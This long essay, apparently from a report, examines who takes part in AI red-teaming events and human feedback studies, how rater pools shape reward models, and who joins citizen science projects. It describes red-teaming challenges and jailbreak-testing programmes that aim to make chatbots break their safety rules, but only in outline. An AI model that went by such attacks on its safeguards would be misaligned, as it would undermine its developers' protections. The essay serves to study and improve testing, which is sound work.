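In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, could try to break chatbots from eight developers. The organisers reported 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations in their Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They chose the venue partly because hackers would already be there.

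The organisers also worked to bring in other people. They sponsored students through a network of 16 community colleges (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House post), and Black Tech Street, a group that promotes Black economic development through technology, brought more than 60 residents of the historic Greenwood district. Before the event, the organisers expected more than 3,000 people, including 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. Fewer people took part, but 220 of them were community college students.

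Those students and the Black Tech Street group made up about one in eight participants. Most of the others probably came from the conference crowd. OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) reports that the organisers collected no demographic information, so nobody can check how varied this group was.

The format also limited who could take part. There were 156 laptops, and each participant had 50 minutes. About 2,500 people queued on the first day, more than took part over the full two and a half days, so at least a couple of hundred must have queued without getting a turn. The top prizes were graphics processors that sold for about $4,500 each, which would appeal most to people who build AI models. A Stanford computer science student who specialised in AI came first.

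The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong or to invent a place, and these largely determined which faults people looked for. Weidinger and colleagues compared the conversations with those from Anthropic's crowdworkers, those from STAR, and chats that users of a proprietary chatbot had flagged as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 from each source, and software sorted them into 20 groups by meaning. Seven of the groups show how little the sources overlapped:

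| Subject of conversation | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR | Chats flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3% | 13% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Maths | Under 1% | 9% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
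| Image analysis and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The instructions explain much of this. DEF CON had a maths challenge, and STAR told people to target racial and gender groups. Anthropic's workers had more freedom, so their interest in malicious acts better reflects their own choices, although the example topics may have influenced them. Because both the instructions and the people differed, the comparison can't show what each group would have done with another group's task.

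The users complained mostly about subjects the red-teamers rarely explored. But people who flag a chat are self-selected too, and some may have been annoyed by an unhelpful answer rather than worried about a harmful one. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents, so they couldn't test some everyday uses.

DEF CON held another red-teaming event in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as "less flashy and more procedural" and says it simulated a realistic evaluation of a language model. This format probably suited professionals better than first-time visitors.

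### Open online contests, and a team of top scorers

People can join an online exercise without travelling to DEF CON in Las Vegas. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people in the autumn of 2024. It was part of the pilot for ARIA, a programme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assesses the risks of AI. Several of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercise and had helped to organise the one at DEF CON.

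The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and policymakers, among others. These people may have been much more likely to enrol than the rest of the public, but Kennedy and colleagues don't say how many of them enrolled. In its slides for red-teamers, NIST appealed more broadly for help in improving AI "for people just like you".

The tasks needed no specialist knowledge. People tried to make AI applications reveal the endings of television series, suggest unsuitable recipes or give false travel information. NIST used these failures as stand-ins for more serious problems, such as leaks of private data. It also recruited ordinary testers, who used the same applications without trying to break them.

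In example results from NIST (2025), annotators scored conversations for broken rules on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The red-teamers' conversations scored higher than the ordinary testers' for television (5.4 to 3.3), recipes (4.2 to 2.5) and travel (3.9 to 3.4). The instructions alone could explain this, since only the red-teamers were looking for problems. The questionnaire the red-teamers filled in afterwards covered their strategy and effort but not their background.

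The next exercise, in October 2024, was much more selective. Humane Intelligence and a US government partner ran it in person alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. They picked the team from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot, the top 7% of those who had enrolled. Anyone who couldn't travel would have had to drop out.

The team tested office software, so the organisers were relying on people who were good at extracting television spoilers to be good at this too. That may be reasonable if the skill carries over, but if the pilot's tasks rewarded only certain skills, the team would have been short of others. Kennedy and colleagues say its members came from a wide range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but they give no breakdown. They also give no fault counts for either exercise, which might have shown whether the smaller team found faults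 the larger group had missed.

A contest open to the whole internet can still draw most of its participants from one region. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a challenge to find harmful outputs from image generators. Of its 214 participants, only 88 submitted anything. Web traffic from the first round suggests that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. The rewards were a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, which appeals most to people who need publications. Because of these rewards, the organisers aimed their publicity at academics. They also held hackathons at colleges such as Harvard and Carnegie Mellon.

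### Cultural experts in nine countries

Singapore's government recruited people for their subject knowledge. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers a late 2024 test for cultural bias. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped identify experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and 54 people came to Singapore. Another 308, from seven countries, took part online.

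IMDA says it invited mainly experts in culture and language, not in AI. This seems less true of the Japanese team. Its six members came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association (University of Tokyo, 2024).

Before the event, each national team voted on which biases most needed testing. India's team ranked caste first, South Korea's list included physical appearance, and Vietnam's included prejudice against younger people. IMDA had started the discussion with an American bias test that has no category for caste.

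Local knowledge also helped people recognise biased answers. In one conversation, a model wrote a scene about three Singaporean prisoners, giving the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Singaporeans would recognise the racial stereotypes, but a tester from elsewhere might have missed them.

Everyone tested the models in English and in a language of their own country. They flagged answers that seemed biased, and annotators decided which flags to accept:

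| Type of bias | English flags accepted | Regional-language flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47% | 70% |
| Geography or national identity | 49% | 65% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 56% | 64% |
| Social class or wealth | 46% | 66% |
| Country-specific | 44% | 77% |
| All | 49% | 67% |

IMDA interprets this as a sign that the models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language could have affected the result. The annotators also differed, since IMDA's own staff judged the English answers and an annotator from each country judged the others. If the national annotators were more alert to local insults, or more lenient, they would have accepted more flags even if the models had behaved identically. The percentages also leave out answers that nobody flagged, so they don't measure how often the models gave biased answers.

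By IMDA's count, the invited experts produced about 30 accepted flags each in half a day, compared with about six per participant in the online challenge, which ran for twelve days. Annotators accepted a similar share of the flags from both groups, 60% and 61%, so the online participants may have been just as good at recognising bias but put in less time.

Even so, IMDA says that a small group of experts may not have covered each country's range of cultures and languages. The in-person event tested only one Indian language, Hindi, although the online event added Tamil.

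When Singapore repeated the exercise in January 2026, it changed the subject to leaks of confidential data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that institutes in 14 countries nominated the testers, who now included AI developers and cybersecurity specialists alongside linguists and sociologists. Each of the more than 80 participants solved at least one challenge in English and one in their regional language, but only six solved all seven in both. Everyone had to be proficient in English, which would have excluded some people who knew a regional language well.

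### Applicants graded by a model

Anthropic also changed how it found red-teamers for a later programme, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It invited 405 people, mostly through an announcement on its website. Applicants described their experience of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and answered open-ended questions. The language model Claude 3 Opus then graded their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers.

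People who never look at an AI company's website were unlikely to see the announcement, and the form would have put off some who saw it. The grading then favoured people who could explain their skill in writing, so a talented tester who wrote two careless sentences might have scored poorly for effort. Checking applicants' ethics makes sense, though, when the work involves finding ways around a company's safeguards.

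This route was better suited than the Mechanical Turk task to finding people who already knew how to break a model, but less suited to finding people who would notice a harm because of where they grew up or what had happened to them. This is because the form, judging by Anthropic's description, had no questions about either.

### What interviews reveal about practitioners

Researchers have also interviewed people who do red-teaming outside organised events. The backgrounds they report depend heavily on where they looked:

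| Study | People interviewed | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) | 28 | Very mixed, from senior engineers and professors to an artist and a worker at a cannabis farm |
| *Organization Matters* (2025) | 15 | Six at technology companies, five university researchers, two at independent red-teaming firms, two on government projects |
| *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) | 22 | All computer scientists, including 15 PhD students |

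The field may have become more professional since 2023, but the studies' methods could also explain this pattern. For the 2026 study, researchers looked for people connected to 107 published datasets and code repositories, which would lead them mostly to computer scientists. *Organization Matters* left out anyone whose red-teaming didn't involve harm to users, so its sample may contain few people who work only on technical security.

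People also decided whether to be interviewed. Three of the 16 industry practitioners invited to the 2026 study agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60 people. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* reports a mostly male sample, partly because only four of the twelve women and non-binary people the researchers approached agreed. The interviews show that a cannabis-farm worker can be a red-teamer, but we can't use them to estimate how common such people are.

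### Skill or breadth

A narrow pool of testers is appropriate for some kinds of red-teaming. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon needs testers who can tell whether its instructions would work, which most people can't do. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their own workers could judge such answers, and suggested asking specialist organisations to do this testing. The people most capable of misusing those answers are also a small and unusual group, so testers who resemble the general public would be a poor guide to what that group could do.

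Red-teaming doesn't always require technical skill. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) concludes that breaking an AI system doesn't require advanced mathematical methods, and that human judgement is crucial. This weakens the case for using only machine-learning specialists, though it doesn't mean untrained people would do as well.

Those who favour a broad pool argue that experts miss harms they have never encountered. Austin Carson, who helped to organise the DEF CON challenge, said that developers can't rely on "a small group that lacks the context of our lives". In ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence suggests, based on the results, paying less attention to elaborate hacks and more to how chatbots reinforce users' own misconceptions. One chatbot had written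 about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, although the country is not a significant producer. People with ordinary misconceptions could be good at finding that kind of fault.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) gives another reason to involve the public, which is to make people more aware of how AI can fail and to put communities' concerns at the centre of testing. That could be worthwhile even if the public found no faults that experts had missed.

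STAR is the best evidence on this dispute because it controlled who attacked which target. Outsiders were about as good as a group's own members at provoking harmful replies, which suggests that a narrow pool can carry out well-chosen attacks. But outsiders were less likely to recognise hate speech in the replies. They were also told which group to target, whereas in Singapore the national teams themselves added caste and prejudice against the young to the list.

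A larger pool of red-teamers doesn't always help. If each of n people independently has a chance q of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose a chatbot has two faults, one technical and the other a local stereotype. A specialist has a 20% chance of finding the technical fault, and a member of the public has a 0.1% chance. Someone who knows the stereotype has a 20% chance of finding it, and nobody else, including the specialists, has any chance.

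| Panel | Finds the technical fault | Finds the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 20 specialists | 99% | 0% |
| 200 members of the public, 10 of whom know the stereotype | 18% | 89% |
| 15 specialists and 5 people who know the stereotype | 96% | 67% |

Hiring another 20 specialists would leave the panel's chance of finding the stereotype at zero. Replacing five of the original 20 with people who could recognize it would only slightly reduce the chance of finding the technical fault, and would give the panel a good chance of finding both.

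That advantage depends on how many attempts the five newcomers make. If a person who makes ten attempts has a 20% chance of finding the stereotype, a single attempt gives about a 2% chance. Five people who each tried once would have only an 11% chance of finding it between them, instead of 67%. An organiser who counted participants but not attempts would still record a mixed panel of 20, much as Anthropic could count 324 workers when about 50 of them had made most of the attempts.

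## What happens to a reward model when the raters change

Participant selection can affect a chatbot's behaviour only if its effect survives several steps. The effect can grow, shrink or disappear at any point along the way:

| Step | What must happen for selection to matter |
|---|---|
| Task to pool | The task attracts people who differ from those who stay away |
| Pool to ratings | Those people judge the same responses differently |
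| Ratings to reward model | The reward model learns the difference |
| Reward model to chatbot | Training on the scores changes what the chatbot writes |

The survey experiments and the prison advert study tested whether a task affects who takes part. PRISM showed that people judge responses differently, but its participants also chose different topics. Researchers have since tested the later steps, though no single study has followed an effect of self-selection from the invitation to the finished chatbot.

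### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings from different groups produce different models. All participants rated responses from the same collection, so the groups could not differ in what they chose to discuss.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and removed about a quarter of them for inattention, rushing or other signs of poor-quality answers. That left 1,095 people, of whom 563 were in the United States, 525 were in Germany and seven did not give a country. All the prompts concerned gender, and some came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. A small model without safety filtering wrote the responses, and was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

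Each participant read five of 1,761 prompts with their responses and rated each response on a five-point scale for:

- toxicity, meaning rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on a group;
- emotional awareness, meaning that it correctly identified and considered the user's emotions;
- sensitivity and openness;
- helpfulness;
- stereotypical gender bias.

This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each of the five qualities. Men tended to find the responses less toxic than women did. Conservative participants tended to find them more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants tended to find them more emotionally aware than White participants did. Country made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

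Ali and colleagues describe men's ratings as 18% less toxic, but this figure is a change in odds, and the difference in percentage points is smaller. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. If half of White participants found a response emotionally aware, about 59% of comparable Black participants would.

The researchers then trained separate copies of a model on toxicity ratings from women and from men, and on emotional awareness ratings from liberals and from conservatives, and from White and from Black participants. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison and repeated the training with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

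The training method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO gives each response an implied score:

score = ln(chance that the new model writes it ÷ chance that the original model writes it).

It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to raise the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, much as developers do when training a reward model. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about how ratings change a model's responses, but only indirect evidence about reward models.

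Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Averaged across the seven models:

- training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings;
- training on White participants' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' ratings;
- training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's ratings.

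GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness as either 0 or 1, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more responses in every hundred scored 1. It scored toxicity anywhere from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.035 is 3.5% of the scale. All three differences were statistically significant. They were also specific to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

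These scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness and don't show that one group gave better feedback. Nobody asked conservative or Black participants to judge the models trained on their ratings. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but the experts might not have agreed with the participants.

The reason the groups' ratings had these effects is also unclear. If conservatives gave every response a higher rating than liberals did, both groups could still rank the responses in the same order. The groups were matched only in their number of ratings, so the difference between White and Black participants could partly reflect their politics or where they lived. The 138 Black participants in the sample could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

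### Group differences compared with design choices

Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. The table shows how much the first option in each row improved the scores compared with the second. A dash means the researchers either did not make the comparison or found no significant difference.

| Comparison | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in emotional awareness |
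|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 | – |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | – | 0.049 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | – | 0.046 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 | – |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| Keeping every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 | – |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model write several responses to a prompt and trains it towards those that score above the group's average. The choice between DPO and GRPO affected toxicity about four times as much as the choice between women's and men's ratings. The training method affected emotional awareness only slightly more than the raters' politics or ethnicity did.

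The choice of raters also looks more important when compared with the effect of training. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised the emotional awareness score by 0.083, and the gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half that size. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings.

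Some of the design effects may come from the amount of data. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings would have left about 260 responses. Majority voting and averaging both reduce several ratings of a response to one, but averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Averaging also preserves some information about how strongly the minority disagreed, which majority voting discards.

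Self-selection would usually have a smaller effect than these comparisons suggest, because the researchers replaced one group entirely with another. In the earlier example, the rating task that appealed to enthusiasts raised their share from 50% to 71%. If a similar shift towards liberals changed the model in proportion, it would raise emotional awareness by about 0.21 × 0.049, or one percentage point. But the effect may not be proportional, and when opinion is almost evenly split, even a small shift can reverse which response wins.

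### What a set of comparisons can reveal

Ali and colleagues used only prompts about gender, so their participants could not teach the models anything directly about, for example, medical advice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of a preference dataset into three parts:

**chance of a prompt × chance of two responses to it × chance that a rater prefers the first.**

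Only the last part is the rater's judgement of the responses. The first two determine the measurable preferences, which are the differences between responses that a rater could express a view on. The expressed preferences are the measurable ones that help predict the raters' choices.

Suppose a developer asks a million people to compare two refusals to answer a question about abortion. The developer can learn which wording people prefer, but not whether they would rather have had an answer. Recruiting more raters, or a more representative group, would not help. The developer would have to include a response that answers the question.

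To find measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues used software to learn 32 recurring differences between responses in each of seven datasets, and a language model to describe each difference in words. They then estimated how each difference changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

On average, predicting the raters' choices from these differences achieved 67% of the improvement over guessing that an ordinary reward model achieved. The remaining third is unexplained. The differences are also only correlated with the choices, so they may not be the reasons people chose as they did.

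PRISM and Community Alignment (the dataset presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) show how much the model responses matter. Both projects gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or gave practical steps.

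Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is how each project generated its responses. PRISM collected responses independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values. The participants wrote the prompts, so they could also have contributed. Who takes part can therefore affect which preferences can be measured, as well as which ones people express.

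Some of the expressed preferences are hard to interpret without knowing what people asked:

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 points |
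| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |

The result in the last row may reflect off-topic responses rather than a lack of concern for the environment among Community Alignment's raters. When the researchers read the examples, sustainability usually had little to do with the prompt, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who asks for birthday present ideas, for example, may reasonably dislike a lecture on packaging. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

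Data from Arena and Anthropic seem to show opposite views of refusals. Arena's visitors judge responses to their own prompts, so those who vote on a refusal often wanted the answer. Anthropic's red-teamers picked out harmful replies for the company to penalize. The conflict could therefore come as much from the instructions and prompts as from a difference in values between volunteers and paid workers.

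### How a few ratings can change a reward model

A small number of votes can have a large effect on a reward model if they concern the same issue. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested whether it could pick the safe response from several options. It was right 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer, its accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its performance on other subjects did not change significantly.

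Those votes came from two releases that contained about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before the researchers filtered them. Selection could therefore matter most on a sensitive subject where a few people supply most of the relevant ratings. But a different pool of raters would not reverse all of those votes, so its effect would probably be smaller.

The formatting a reward model favours may also change with its raters. Of the features Movva and colleagues tested in Community Alignment, individual raters differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If a task attracted many more people who prefer paragraphs, a reward model could learn to favour paragraphs without learning different moral or political values.

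### The model underneath the reward model

Changing the raters changes only part of a reward model, because developers usually build it from a base model, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten public reward models by having each one score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and had learned from the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured variations of "Freedom".

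In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was part of a wider pattern. They compared how ten public reward models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "friendship". The models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

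When scoring answers for the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, slightly below the conventional threshold for a medium effect. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

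These ten models differed in size, developer and training data, so the comparison alone can't prove that the base model was responsible. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the original Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training.

To describe the difference between two language models, they calculated what a reward model would have to favour to turn one into the other. If the first model gives a word probability p and the second gives it probability q, the word's score is

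½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The score is high when the second model is much more likely than the first to use the word, and close to zero when neither model would use it. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, with Llama as the second model. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair.

They then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference data and settings, which isolates the effect of the base model much better. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models in how they ranked agency and communion words narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

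Training on more data did not always remove the differences between base models. A reward model built on Qwen, a third base model, still favoured communion more strongly than the others after training on over 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between public Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserved some of the base models' abilities and may have preserved their preferences too.

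Many feedback projects, including PRISM and the experiment by Ali and colleagues, are smaller than this. A developer who recruits a perfectly representative pool for such a project could still end up with a reward model whose preferences partly come from its base model.

The comparisons may not have contained much information about love or freedom. If people mostly compare recipes and computer code, their choices do little to change how a reward model ranks such words. The base model's preferences might fade faster if the prompts and responses directly tested them, but the researchers did not vary the comparisons in this way.

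Movva and colleagues also question whether results from one-word answers apply to the questions people normally ask chatbots. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for longer high-scoring answers, but many of these were strings of words and emojis unlike a normal reply.

These experiments therefore don't show that base models matter more than raters in general, because none of them varied both and measured the results on the same scale. The ranking of words like "Love" can't be compared directly with a 0.049 difference in emotional awareness.

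### Comparing reward models with public opinion

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups. Elle turned data from PRISM and American opinion surveys into multiple-choice questions and had each reward model score the possible answers. Elle then converted the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each answer. Alignment ranged from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

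Absolute alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. Across reward models, alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

Part of that range may come from how widely each reward model spreads its scores. Suppose 70% of people choose answer A and 30% choose B. A reward model that scores the answers 1 and 0 produces percentages of 73% and 27%, a close match. One that scores them 10 and 0 produces almost 100% and 0%, although both models score A higher. Christian and colleagues' ten reward models had score variances ranging from less than 0.001 to about 12.

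The order in which reward models matched different groups was more consistent from model to model. Across the opinion surveys, the rank correlation averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Overall, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

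Elle argues that this consistency matters because training depends on how a reward model ranks responses, not on its absolute scores. That is true, but the 0.67 figure describes a ranking of groups, not of responses. Two reward models can both match Southerners better than Northerners and still disagree about which response to a particular question is best.

The results can't show how much of the pattern came from the raters, because Elle compared existing reward models, which differed in their base models and training data, and did not train new ones on different groups' ratings. Telling the reward models which group to represent hardly helped, so developers can't rely on such instructions to make up for an unrepresentative pool of raters.

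A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model has the intended social preferences. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) examined 24 models with published scores on a standard benchmark. Higher-scoring models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. For gender, the correlation was −0.37, so higher scores were not associated with less stereotyping.

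The wording of a test can also make a reward model's values appear to change. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave one model clearer instructions for a test of everyday moral judgement, its accuracy rose from 39% to almost 100%. A developer who compares reward models trained on feedback from two pools of raters should therefore try several versions of a test before concluding that the raters taught them different values.

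Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with volunteers on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. On this measure, 0.29 means that a reward model and the volunteers put a random pair of items in the same order about 64% of the time, if there are no ties.

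That gap doesn't show that the reward models misrepresent the public. The website's users are self-selected volunteers, and the data contain no details about them. The volunteers also saw pictures and could ask for more information, while the reward models received only text. A representative sample might have agreed with the reward models either more or less than the volunteers did.

### Demographic groups and volunteers

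*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes closer to changing the pool of raters. It compares training on data from all of PRISM's raters, training on data from a subset representative of the United States, and training with panels based on sortition (choosing people by lot). PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters also changes the conversations the model learns from. The paper notes that such differences in the training data can affect how much a model changes, even with the same number of training steps.

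The lottery for those panels drew only from people who had already volunteered for PRISM, so it excluded anyone who had ignored the invitation. Ali and colleagues likewise compared liberals with conservatives who had joined their study, but did not compare participants with people who hadn't joined.

Comparing demographic groups can therefore miss self-selection. Suppose the enthusiasts and cautious people in the earlier example are equally common among men and women, and that enthusiasm affects both sexes' decisions to take part in the same way. The pool could be half women, and 71% of each sex in it would be enthusiasts. A reward model trained on the women's ratings would be much the same as one trained on the men's. The developer might conclude that who takes part hardly matters, even though both models would favour the direct answer and most of the population would prefer the refusal.

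An experiment on self-selection would have to vary the invitation. A developer could randomly send people one of two versions, as in the bird-watching survey, and ask everyone who accepted to rate the same responses. The developer could then train one reward model on each group's ratings, with the same base model and equal numbers of ratings, to see whether the wording of the invitation changed what the models learned. This experiment would still provide no information about people who would refuse both invitations.

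## Citizen science: who joins which project

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or analyse data, usually without pay. Zooniverse, the largest website for analysing data this way, hosts many projects at once. Volunteers can sort galaxies by shape, identify animals in photographs or transcribe handwritten letters, and can stop whenever they like. The projects share a website and many features, so the effect of subject and task on who takes part is easier to see than in most AI feedback.

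### Who joins which Zooniverse project

Between November 2009 and June 2013, more than 340,000 volunteers from 198 countries made 54 million classifications (completed tasks, such as labelling an image) in 17 Zooniverse projects. Volunteers did not have to give their gender, so Zooniverse's team used software to guess it from the first names they registered with. Where the software was confident, women had made about 30% of the contributions.

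Women made up more than half of the volunteers in three nature projects (Snapshot Serengeti, Whale FM and Notes from Nature) but less than 20% in two astronomy projects (Galaxy Zoo and Planet Hunters).

Women's share also varied by country, from 25% in the United Kingdom and Australia to 44% in India. Women who have few openings in professional science may turn to citizen science instead. But the software could also have made more mistakes with names from some countries than others.

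Most volunteers lived in North America and Western Europe. Population, income per person, internet access and school enrolment together accounted for over 85% of the variation in how many classifications each country contributed. Countries with more people usually contribute more, but the share of people using the internet still had a correlation of 0.80 with contributions after adjustment for population. The effects of income and school enrolment are harder to separate. The estimated effect of income is positive in a model that includes school enrolment and negative in one that leaves it out.

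Language probably also affects who joins. *Quantifying online citizen science* (Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues, 2023) ranked countries by Zooniverse participants per inhabitant in September 2019. Six of the top ten were English-speaking, and the Netherlands, where many people speak good English, came second.

### Supernova Hunters and its weekly images

Spiers, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Everyone counts?*, compared the first 100 days of 63 Zooniverse projects. They measured how unevenly volunteers shared the work with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person does almost everything. These were the most and least equal projects:

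| | Microscopy Masters | Supernova Hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Registered volunteers | 1,343 | 1,689 |
| Median classifications per volunteer | 7 | 17 |
| Most classifications by one volunteer | 280 | 103,069 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.54 | 0.94 |

One person made about 15% of all the classifications by registered volunteers in Supernova Hunters.

The project's schedule may help explain this. Activity in most projects peaks at launch and then falls quickly. Supernova Hunters released a small batch of new images every week and emailed its volunteers, who soon finished the batch. Some volunteers began to turn up before the email arrived. Anyone who came late would have found little left to do.

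The project's volunteers were mainly men over 65. Spiers and colleagues suggest that its schedule may have shut out people who couldn't set aside time every week during the working day. However, the project followed that schedule because its data arrived in small batches, not as an experiment, and there was no earlier version to compare it with.

Astronomy may have attracted many of these men anyway. Across five astronomy projects, including Supernova Hunters, men accounted for 75% of page views, compared with 44% across five ecology projects. The subject is a weaker explanation for the volunteers' age, because another astronomy project, Poppin' Galaxy, was most popular with people aged 18 to 24. These figures come from Google Analytics, which had no age or sex for about half of the users, and they are weighted toward people who open many pages. A better test would be to randomly assign volunteers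 to receive the same images either weekly or all at once.

### Participants in other projects

Papers published between 2000 and June 2022 give demographic details for 157 citizen science projects, most of them outdoors or otherwise hands-on. Women averaged 46% of participants in biodiversity projects and 30% in the physical sciences. Biodiversity projects also had a higher proportion of retired people than health projects.

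About 17% of participants in health projects were not white, compared with 8% in biodiversity projects, although only 14 projects supplied this data. Some health projects investigate a problem in a particular community, such as the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. That could attract people who would not join a bird count.

A project's structure also seems to matter. In statistical models, online projects had higher proportions of women and of people with graduate degrees than hands-on projects. The result for women is less certain, because the simple average proportion of women in online projects was 45%, almost the same as for all projects.

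Strasser and colleagues studied a much larger group, using more than 14 million accounts opened on 16 large online projects since 1999. They guessed gender from usernames that contained a first name:

| Project | What participants do | Men | Share of work by the most active 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | Lend their computers for scientific calculations | 92% | 71% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Classify images of galaxies | 68% | 79% |
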